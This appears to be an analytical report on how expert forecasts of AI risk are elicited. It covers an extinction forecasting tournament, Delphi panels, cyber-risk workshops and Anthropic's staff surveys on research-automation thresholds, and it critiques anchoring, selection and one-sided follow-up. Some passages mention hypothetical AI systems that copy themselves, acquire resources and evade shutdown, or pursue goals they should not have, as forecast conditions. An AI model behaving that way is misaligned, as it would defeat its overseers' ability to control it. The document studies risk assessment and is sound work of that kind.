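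Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, which seems about right. Listing somebody's arguments is a fairly weak test of understanding them. Three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

The rewards are harder to dismiss as a reason forecasters barely moved. Some readers wondered whether the tournament's extinction estimates were low because nobody could be paid after extinction. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander replied that most of the money was for other things, such as persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller disasters, and guesses about what others would say. That eases the worry about low estimates, but it also means that nobody earned anything by correcting their own extinction forecast.

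Karger and colleagues suggest that this matters because people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by an outcome soon. They point out that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern fits their explanation, but it fits equally well with a sincere belief that the danger will come from systems nobody has built yet.

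### Choosing people who disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics with very low forecasts and concerned participants they expected to answer above 10%. They left out the people in between, who may have been the easiest to persuade, so the result is a poor guide to how a typical AI researcher would respond to eight weeks of argument.

Picking people with extreme answers can also create false convergence, because an extreme answer is partly due to chance and the same person's next answer is usually less extreme. This was probably a minor problem here, at least for the sceptics, because the organisers chose them by their 2022 forecasts and then collected new ones at the start of the study. In the new forecasts, the highest sceptic was at 3% and the lowest concerned participant was at 4%, a gap of only one percentage point between the groups.

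Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the tournament's organisers chose experts by their publications and work history rather than their estimates. Many of the AI experts gave figures that were also common among superforecasters, but the two groups' final medians still differed by a factor of nearly eight.

### Attachment to one's own number

Everyone in the collaboration gave a figure before the debate began, and the sceptics had already given one in the tournament. They may have adjusted too little from their earlier figures, but they gave very different ones when a question described new evidence.

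The organisers asked for many such conditional forecasts, and both groups said some events would change their estimates substantially. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body concluded by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 2% if researchers found a widely accepted theoretical way to keep advanced AI under control.

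Forecasters can easily say they would revise, though, and may not follow through. Because the answers are on record, the institute can check whether they do.

Public commitment may have made people more attached to their numbers. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of two versions of the tournament paper, quotes the 2025 journal version on this point. Its content is labelled as unverified. According to the quotations, forecasters weren't necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and Karger and colleagues now think this may have been a mistake, since people change their minds more easily in private and when they haven't publicly committed to a view. The later collaboration used video calls, so its participants were hardly anonymous to each other either.

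To isolate attachment to a first estimate, the organisers would have needed a group that heard the arguments before giving any figure, and neither study had one. The tournament also included a background list of earlier AI forecasts, so an expert who stayed close to 5% could have been sticking to the list's number or to her own.

### Different standards of evidence

The sceptics generally distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. If someone thinks a clever argument for catastrophe would sound about as convincing whether or not AI was dangerous, hearing one gives her little reason to revise her forecast. Leaving it unchanged for that reason isn't anchoring, though she may be wrong about the argument. The concerned participants thought base rates were of little use for a technology without precedent, so they didn't revise much when sceptics pointed out how slowly the world usually changes.

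The conditional forecasts support this explanation. Both groups gave a 5% chance that researchers would find the theoretical solution by 2030. Finding it would have cut the concerned group's median estimate by more than 90%, but the median sceptic would not have changed their estimate. Sceptics did expect to revise their estimates in response to demonstrations, such as the METR finding or an AI system that interfered in an election on its own initiative.

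However, people don't always apply their standards evenly. Sceptics and concerned participants both argued that an outcome was unlikely because it required many things to happen. Sceptics were referring to what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe, and concerned participants to what would have to go right for survival. Each group found this kind of argument more persuasive when it supported their own view.

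The underlying disagreement was about speed. Nearly everyone expected powerful AI (AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields) by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median forecast for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

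The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of terrible outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and widespread misery. Some of this agreement comes from the broader list of outcomes, but the forecasts still show that the sceptics didn't regard AI as harmless and were willing to give a large probability.

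The tournament's exit survey also supports this. Hadshar reports the median estimate of the chance of human extinction under different assumptions. In those assumptions, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction before 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
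| Extinction before 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row, six times in the second and just over twice in the third. The two groups disagree less when the question assumes AGI, and less still when it allows another century. These medians cover only survey respondents, and the survey's wording was looser than the tournament's.

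Nothing due to happen by 2030 seemed likely to settle the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues collected some 250 ideas for near-term events that might do so and asked for forecasts on the most promising. The answer to the METR question was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides the most. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the expected narrowing was about one percentage point, or 5%. Most of this would come from the concerned participant lowering their forecast if METR found nothing.

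Arithmetic limits how much a consistent sceptic with a very low estimate can expect to move, however open-minded she is, so small revisions don't by themselves show that evidence can't bridge the two worldviews. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later being at 1% or above, because that alone would put the average of her possible future estimates above 0.1%.

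Distrust of the other side's reasoning and a different view of the world are also hard to separate. Someone who believes that the world changes slowly will be suspicious of arguments for sudden change, and that suspicion will sustain the belief. Participants' written reasons show that the two went together, but not which came first. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open the possibility that both come partly from motives that have little to do with evidence.

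### Waiting for one's peers

Group loyalty might also keep people from changing their forecasts. One tournament participant thought strong team identities had encouraged tribal stubbornness, and moderators of the later project stepped in a few times when discussions became combative. Neither study measured loyalty directly, and the best evidence is an unexpected result about which questions mattered most to people.

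To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much uncertainty each participant could expect to lose by learning the answer, which they call the value of information. If a participant's estimate of catastrophe is *p*, her uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Suppose she gives an event a probability *q*, and would revise to *p*₁ if it happened and *p*₀ if it didn't. The value of learning whether it happened is

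H(*p*) − [*q* H(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) H(*p*₀)]

In the study's example, Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she has to lower it to 15.7% if that doesn't happen. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which made this a fairly informative question by the study's standards.

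For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' top question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction by AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. The concerned group's top question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say their estimate of catastrophe had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

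Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely informational than normative influence, with people assuming that peers they trust must have seen something important. That is sensible, because a superforecaster who knows that other superforecasters demand hard evidence can infer that they have found some. But someone who conformed out of loyalty to the group would give the same answers, and would probably describe their reasons the same way.

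The wording also exaggerates how little each side cared about the other's opinions. Both questions describe a group moving toward its opponents' view. A sceptic at 0.1% learns little from hearing that a worried researcher has gone from 30% to 15%, since she already thought 30% was far too high. A fairer test of whose opinion matters would also have included how she would respond if those researchers became more worried.

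Even purely informational influence can keep a group's forecasts from changing. If every superforecaster waits for the group's median to move before revising much, the median may not move, even though many of them would follow it.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions. Three concern test scores, and the fourth concerns gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

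| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Their median year for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

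If we treat the two groups as rival theories of AI progress, these results favour the experts, who gave the actual outcome of each question between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the other group did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because the questions aren't independent. The same rapid improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so the true combined ratio is probably much closer to that for a single question.

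It is also evidence about how fast AI improves, which is only part of the disagreement about extinction. The exit survey gives a rough idea of how much this part matters. If superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median would rise from 0.225% to 1%, half the 2% that experts gave without that assumption. A much earlier arrival could justify a bigger increase, and so could the possibility that forecasters who misjudged AI progress this badly also misjudged other things about AI.

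Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Climate experts expected too much progress, the opposite of the AI experts' mistake. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

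The institute also checked whether people who did well on the near-term questions tended to hold particular views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so they don't support dismissing either the high or the low estimates as the work of bad forecasters. They also don't show that near-term and long-term forecasting skill are unrelated, since most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and many were about unlikely events that, as expected, didn't happen.

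Participants stopped updating their tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so we can't tell from the scores whether the superforecasters revised their views on extinction after these mistakes. More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

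## Delphi panels and risk-modelling workshops on AI

Most panels on AI risk allow much less argument than the adversarial collaboration did. Three recent exercises used the Delphi method or the IDEA protocol, and in each one participants saw numbers just before estimating because of choices the organisers made.

### A Delphi panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts (79%), compared with about half in the 2022 tournament.

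Experts rated only the risks they knew something about, so the number of raters varies from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once assuming that governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with the risk.

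"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The table gives the panel's mean probability of a catastrophe from each of the five risks it rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
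| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks were above 10%. With mitigations, only five were, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), but all 24 stayed above 5%. These figures are far higher than the 0.35% that the tournament's AI experts gave for a catastrophe by 2030, mostly because that question defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of the world's population.

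### How much depends on the scale

Saeri and colleagues warn that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes in the severity scale could move individual risks across it. They made one such change after the pilot, raising the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The "severe" level still ends at $10 billion, so an expert who expects a loss of $50 billion has no correct level to choose.

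The thresholds for different harms don't match either. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss are both the minimum for a catastrophe, which, taken literally, values a life at $100,000. Experts choose which harm to consider, so one who thinks mainly about money will reach the top level much sooner than one who thinks mainly about deaths.

The size of the panel matters too. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, so if one of them cut their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 10%, the panel's mean would fall from 12% to about 10%.

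The five boxes may also work as an anchor. Someone with little idea how to divide 100 points could start from 20 in each box and adjust. Suppose an expert would put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% if asked directly, but the boxes shift her answer a quarter of the way toward 20%, to 5.75%. A shift of this size in everybody's answers would put all 24 risks above 5%, even if the experts thought most of them very unlikely to end in catastrophe. Nobody has shown that this happened, and at least one expert put no points on catastrophe for discrimination by AI. The organisers could test for it by giving half the panel a scale that merges "negligible" with "minor" and checking whether that half gives higher catastrophe figures.

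### When the old answer is already in the box

In the second and third rounds, the organisers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save effort. Each risk required ten severity figures and 28 ratings, and the average expert claimed knowledge of about eight risks, which comes to about 320 entries per expert.

An expert can leave an answer unchanged because she considered the feedback and stands by her answer, or because she scrolled past the feedback. Revising also takes more work for some questions than others. Changing a vulnerability rating only requires choosing another option, but raising the probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 15% requires taking five points from another level, since the total must stay at 100. An expert who mildly feels that her figure is slightly low may not bother to change it.

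Few people could remember 320 entries from a month earlier, so if the boxes had been empty, many would have given slightly different figures without having changed their minds. The organisers would have had trouble telling those changes from real revisions. Pre-filling the boxes removes this noise, but it also makes unchanged answers much weaker evidence of a considered view.

The organisers considered anchoring in other parts of the survey. They kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short partly because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored people. They also thought a three-year horizon might anchor experts too heavily on what AI can do now.

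### Histograms and AI-written summaries

As feedback, experts saw histograms of the panel's answers, other people's comments without names, and summaries of those comments written by AI.

A histogram gives experts more information than a mean and can shift their estimates in a different direction. Suppose that out of 100 experts, 60 put the probability of a catastrophe at 2%, 25 put it at 15%, and 15 put it at 60%. The mean is about 14%. An expert at 2% who sees only the mean may feel she should raise her estimate, because it is a seventh of the panel's figure. If she sees the histogram, she learns that most of the panel gave the same estimate she did. An expert at 60% learns from the histogram that she is in a small minority, but also that 14 others agree with her, which may make it easier to keep her estimate.

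A summary can influence people through what it puts first and how common it makes each view sound. Saeri and colleagues reproduce the summary on AI systems that pursue their own goals. It opens with the views of experts who expect substantial to severe harm and mentions a prediction that by 2030 AI could do engineering tasks lasting 40 to 80 hours. The views of experts who doubt that AI has goals at all come near the end. The summary also describes scepticism about mitigations as dominant, just where the reader has to decide how much mitigations would help.

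The example lists 12 comments on people's reasoning, although 125 experts had claimed knowledge of this risk. A phrase such as "multiple experts" could therefore refer to three or four people, and the histogram is a much better guide to how common a view is. Everybody also reads the same summary, so if it misrepresents an argument, the whole panel may make the same mistake.

Anyone who distrusted the summary could read the full comments, and some people clearly did. One expert was surprised that so few others saw a high risk of toxic content in arts and recreation. Another complained that panel members were ignoring users' part in producing such content. Both had read the feedback and weren't persuaded. But the researchers picked the published comments for clarity and variety, so we can't tell from them how many experts disputed the feedback, accepted it, or never read it.

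### Agreement in the last round

The published results describe the panel's ratings but not how they changed between rounds, which makes the findings on agreement harder to interpret. For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers declared a consensus when at least 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it (one supplementary file gives the second figure as 50%). They regard ratings that meet this standard as genuine agreement.

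They may be right, but the final ratings can't show it, because people who simply copied the tallest bar in a histogram would meet the same standard for consensus. The consensus would be much more convincing if most of it already existed in the first round, before anybody had seen a histogram.

### Benchmark tasks in order of difficulty

The revisions are easier to study in a much smaller exercise. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports each participant's first and second estimates, except those of two people who misunderstood the question.

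The organisers held a two-hour online workshop about a criminal group that tries to plant malware in a large company. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of developing and deploying the malware at 25% without help from a language model. The workshop's participants had to estimate the chance with a model's help. To indicate how capable the model was, the organisers showed them the hardest puzzle it could solve from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it.

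The five tasks ranged from one that took the fastest team 7 minutes to one that took 330. Participants had seven and a half minutes to read about a task and enter an estimate in an online spreadsheet, five minutes to discuss it in their group, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate.

The organisers invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two of the eleven couldn't attend, two left after the first hour, and two were excluded because they misread the question. Estimates for the three hardest tasks therefore come from five people, three in one discussion group and two in the other. The means below are calculated from their individual answers.

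| Fastest human time | Group A, first | Group A, second | Group B, first | Group B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.0% | 28.3% | 41.8% | 27.0% |
| 42 minutes | 43.0% | 41.5% | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| 123 minutes | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 244 minutes | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| 330 minutes | 70.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% |

(Group B's high starting figure comes from one person who said 75% and then cut it to 30%.)

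Murray and colleagues conclude from these answers that the language models of the time raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve every Cybench task would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

### What five minutes of discussion did

Participants made 29 pairs of estimates, left 10 of them unchanged, and typically moved by about one percentage point. But the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in the group shrank in nine of the ten discussions, and in the tenth there was no gap to begin with.

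The largest increase came on the fourth task, when one member of Group A went from 40% to 55%. The other two had said 55% and 60%, so this person gave the average of their estimates a weight of 0.86, more than twice the weight that people in the candy-counting experiment gave to strangers. This person may have deferred to the others or been persuaded by a good argument. We can't tell which, because the written reasons accompany only the first estimates.

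Members of each group converged, but the groups moved apart. Group A came to think that many criminals have limited skills and would benefit greatly from a model that can solve hard problems. Group B thought that puzzles are weak evidence about real attacks, which involve many connected problems, and that few people know how to get good results from a language model. By the last task, the groups' estimates were already 32.5 points apart before discussion, which widened the gap by only about a point.

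After the first task, even the "first" estimates were influenced by earlier discussion. Before the final discussion, one member of Group B wrote that, because of what the group had said earlier, the question to focus on was whether a task resembled a real network rather than whether it was hard. This is a rare written record of other people changing how someone estimates, and comparing first and second estimates on the final task would miss it.

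However, the groups might have diverged even without discussion. The organisers assigned people to groups by employer, not at random, and on the first task Group A's members already gave slightly higher estimates (27% to 35%, against about 25% for two of the three people in Group B).

### Whether harder tasks or later tasks raised the estimates

Some participants later told the organisers that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task. But each task was harder than the one before, so we would also expect estimates to rise if participants judged each task on its merits.

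Someone who started at 28% and added ten points for each new task without reading it would answer 28%, 38%, 48%, 58% and 68%. Group A's final averages were similar, at 28%, 42%, 39%, 58% and 72%. Starting at 27% and adding two and a half points each time closely matches Group B's averages. The participants clearly read the tasks and gave detailed reasons for their answers, but the averages alone don't show that they did. The tasks were always presented in order of difficulty, so no statistical analysis can separate the effect of a task's position from the effect of its difficulty.

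The third task is a partial exception. The fastest human team took about three times as long on it as on the second task, but some participants thought it was no harder for a model. Two members of Group A lowered their final estimates, from 45% to 40% and from 35% to 32%, and one of them explained that the task was tedious and needed less creativity. Any upward pull they felt wasn't strong enough to override their judgment. In Group B, one participant wrote that the task didn't seem much harder than the last one but still went from 27% to 30%, saying it required deep knowledge of Python. That argument may be sound, or it may have served to justify an increase the participant already felt they had to make.

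Showing the tasks to each person in a different random order would separate the effect of a task's position from the effect of its difficulty. If people gave the hardest task 72% when it came last and 55% when it came first, the 17-point difference would be due to the order.

The workshop was small, but its organisers fitted a curve through the answers and suggest using it to get rough estimates for future models from their Cybench scores. In their general methodology, Murray and colleagues describe this as an advantage of linking benchmarks to risk, because later estimates then need less work. If the order of the tasks made the curve too steep, later estimates based on it will contain the same error.

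### Starting from 25%

Several of the workshop's answers show participants working upward from the 25% baseline. On the first two tasks, they gave figures such as 25.1% and 25.5%. Someone thinking about malware from scratch would not arrive at a figure like 25.1%, which adds almost nothing to the baseline.

This is a sensible way to answer, because the question was how much a language model would add, and someone who thinks the model is useless should say 25%. But it makes the results depend on the forecasters who supplied the baseline. No one in the workshop gave a figure below 25%. That is reasonable if a model can't make criminals less effective, but it also means that no one's answer corrected the baseline downward. The organisers could have asked participants for their own baseline before revealing the forecasters' figure, to learn whether the panel agreed with it or merely accepted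 it.

### Fifty estimates for one ransomware attack

The same research organisation, SaferAI, then tried the approach on a larger scale in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into the network and moving around inside it.

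Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine models, in which a criminal group of about ten people holds a small or medium-sized company's data to ransom. Language models served as simulated experts for the other eight. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds.

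The model has ten factors, and estimating each one for AI systems at five levels of ability, represented by five benchmark tasks, would require 50 estimates from experts. Each estimate consists of four numbers, as in IDEA's questions about quantities, so a full set would be 200 numbers per round. To reduce the experts' work, the researchers skipped any factor whose baseline probability was 85% or more.

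### A chain of anchors

An expert who works through one factor sees the baseline first, then gives an estimate for each AI system in turn, starting with the weakest. By the fifth system, she has six possible anchors: the researchers' baseline for the same quantity, her own four earlier answers, and what she remembers of her colleagues' figures from the discussion.

The expert's answers depend on whether she adjusts from her previous answer or from the baseline each time. In this hypothetical example, the baseline is 20% and the first row of the table shows what she would say for each level of ability if she thought about it afresh. The other rows show her answers if she moves only halfway to those figures from each starting point.

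| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh judgment | 25% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Halfway from previous answer | 22.5% | 26% | 33% | 42% | 51% |
| Halfway from baseline | 22.5% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% |

If an expert works from her previous answer, the baseline's influence halves at every step, so by the fifth level a 16-point error in the baseline shifts her estimate by only half a point. If she goes back to the baseline each time, the same error shifts every estimate by eight points.

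In both cases her estimates for the most capable AI systems are too low. The upward pull that workshop participants described could partly offset this error in the same person, so figures that look reasonable may contain two errors.

Because the model multiplies its factors, small errors in each compound into a large error in the total. Suppose an advanced AI system would double the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage. Total losses would then rise sixteenfold. If experts adjust each factor only halfway to its true value on a logarithmic scale, they multiply each by about 1.4, and the model predicts a fourfold rise.

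### What the cyber experts did

Unlike the workshop's organisers, the researchers showed experts all the task descriptions at once. This lets experts compare tasks before estimating anything, which should make each estimate depend less on the one before. But Murray and colleagues suspect that it may also have encouraged steadily rising estimates, since anyone who sees five tasks in a row knows what pattern is expected.

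Two experts broke the pattern. One gave the same estimate for every task on one factor. That might be an extreme case of anchoring, or the expert may have thought that skill at hacking puzzles had no bearing on that factor. The other gave a figure that was a third of the baseline. The researchers think this expert may have ignored the baseline, but the expert could also have thought it was wrong, in which case the figure was a useful correction that the survey had no proper way to record.

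The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Experts would produce this pattern if they all started from the same baseline and adjusted it by different amounts, but also if they were more uncertain about AI systems that don't exist yet. The researchers add that probabilities can't go above 100%, which limits how far apart those estimates can be.

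Estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards, than on Cybench. This hints that experts weren't just adding a fixed amount per task, since they would then have taken the same steps on both benchmarks. But the two benchmarks were used for different factors, so the difference might come from the factors and not the tasks.

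Murray and colleagues themselves raise anchoring as a possible problem with their baselines. They built each baseline model from published data and asked one cybersecurity expert to review it. An expert who reviews a finished model may stay closer to its figures than one who builds a model. Murray and colleagues suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them, though this would cost more. For now, they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

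The main text of their paper does not compare the experts' first-round and second-round estimates, so readers cannot tell from it whether the discussion changed anything.

### What could be tested with published data

The exercises differ a great deal in what an outsider can check.

| | 272-expert Delphi | Benchmark workshop | Cyber risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sets of answers | 214 people, three rounds | 5 people, two rounds | 9 people took part, two rounds |
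| Starting figures | Severity thresholds, then own earlier answers | 25% baseline | Baseline for each factor |
| Order of tasks | Not applicable | Easiest to hardest, one at a time | All shown together |
| Changes between rounds | Not in the published results | Can be calculated for each person | Not in the main text |

The smallest and least reliable of the three studies is the most transparent. Readers can use its published answers to measure how far each participant moved toward the rest of the group, but not to separate the effect of question order from that of question difficulty.

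Saeri and colleagues say that all the data from the Delphi panel are public. If the files separate the three rounds and link each expert's answers, anyone can calculate how many answers changed and whether they moved toward the group. A high share of unchanged answers wouldn't prove that pre-filling was the cause. A better test would compare experts who skipped a question in the first round and answered it in the second with experts who answered it in both. Both groups saw the panel's answers, but only the second group also saw their own earlier figures. If the first group ended up much closer to the middle of the panel, that would suggest that the earlier figures kept the second group from revising, though people who skip questions may also know less and have more reason to follow the group.

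Researchers would also need to know when each kind of feedback appeared. The paper describes feedback before the second and third rounds. Its example for vulnerability covers both rounds, but its example for the severity questions comes only from the third.

For the cyber risk models, every expert's estimates from both rounds, alongside the baselines, would help show whether experts based each estimate on the previous one. If an expert raises her figure for the weakest AI system by five points after the discussion, and her other four figures rise by about as much, she is probably building each on the one before. If only the first changes, she probably judged each level separately. With up to ten factors and nine experts, there would be dozens of such cases.

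None of this would yield an anchoring index, because everyone on each panel received the same starting figures. To calculate one, the organisers would have to randomly vary a baseline, a pre-filled answer or the order of the tasks.

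## Surveys of staff inside AI laboratories

An AI company's employees can try a new model on their own work before release, while outside experts mostly have to judge it from benchmark tasks and other people's reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked groups of its staff whether a new model could do a junior researcher's job, and has used their answers to help decide whether the model crossed a safety threshold.

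### Why a company asks its own staff

Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 defines a capability threshold as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing risk couldn't keep up. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic has to describe the main risks of the model pursuing goals it shouldn't have and explain how it has reduced them.

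Automated tests used to be enough to show that a model couldn't do a researcher's job, because models failed at even short research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, passed most of these tests. On one set of tasks, Anthropic was confident that any model scoring below 0.6 fell short of the threshold, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. But passing doesn't show that a model can do the job, which involves running projects for weeks, interpreting vague instructions and working with other people. Anthropic had no test for those abilities, so it asked people who do the work.

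The chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy, rather than the survey's respondents, made the decision on Opus 4.6, after evaluation teams had summarised the evidence in a report and another internal team had criticised it. But by then the benchmarks were no longer very informative, and Anthropic writes that its conclusion rested primarily on the survey, which had 16 respondents.

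### What the staff answered

| Model | Staff surveyed | Can already replace an entry-level researcher | Could do so within three months | Contacted again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 0 | Not reported | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 | 3 | The 5 who gave these answers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 | 4 | Nobody |

To survey staff about Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 employees who used its coding tool the most. Participants spent over two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, then answered whether it could completely automate a junior researcher. None thought it could, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats.

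The Opus 4.6 survey included staff from a wider range of jobs, because the heaviest users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. Respondents judged whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that runs a model and connects it to other programs). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

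Anthropic then contacted the last five. Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with answering yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the card, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card's results summary gives the outcome as 0 of 16.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. By METR's count, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one didn't directly answer.

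When Anthropic surveyed staff about Mythos Preview, it got similar answers but did not follow up with any respondents, which would have taken five messages. It wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall "with a clarifying dialogue, as they did in the last model release". Anthropic may have been right, but it was discounting these answers because five people had corrected theirs in a different survey about a less capable model.

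Anthropic ran no new survey for Claude Opus 4.8. It judged that model less capable than Mythos Preview and carried over the earlier verdict.

### A rule that didn't last

Anthropic set a rule in advance for the Opus 4.5 survey. The answers would count as evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold if fewer than half of respondents said it could automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity multiplier was below 3×. The median was 2×, a 100% increase.

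The original Opus 4.6 answers would have passed the same rule without any follow-up, since five out of 16 is under a third and the median gain was again 100%. But Anthropic had no fixed rule for the second survey. It only expected that a model over the threshold would get "many" yes answers across most or all areas of its research. Without an agreed number, there was more reason to explain away each yes, and a result of 0 of 16 was more reassuring than 5 of 16 would have been with a set limit above it.

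By the time of Mythos Preview, the estimated productivity gain had reached about 4× (a geometric mean, not a median). Anthropic had also changed the threshold, which now required a model to replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling it. Anthropic argues that a fourfold gain on individual tasks falls well short of doubling progress, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was still surveying staff about an entry-level researcher after dropping that standard from the threshold.

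The surveys are also hard to compare. The mean productivity gain fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, the more capable model, probably because Anthropic had stopped relying on its heaviest users.

### Checking only one side

Suppose a laboratory asks 20 staff whether a model meets a threshold, and five say yes and 15 say no. In each group, one in five people misread the question and would change their answer after a conversation. That makes one mistaken yes and three mistaken noes.

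| Who gets a second conversation | Yes answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 |
| Only the 5 who said yes | 4 |
| All 20 | 7 |

Checking only the people who said yes lowers the count from 5 to 4, when the correct figure is 7. Nobody in this example lies or gives in to pressure. The count is still biased because a conversation with someone who said yes can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and the conversations that could have raised it never took place.

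The error is the number of people who said no times the share of them who would switch, here 15 × 0.2 = 3. Most staff usually say no, so a few mistakes among them matter a lot. If one of the 15 had misread the question, that would cancel out the one mistaken yes.

In the Opus 4.6 survey, the follow-up reduced the number of yes answers from five to zero. If nearly everyone who said yes had misunderstood the question or changed their minds, some of the eleven who said no may have done so too. If two of them switched to yes, the count would be 2 of 16.

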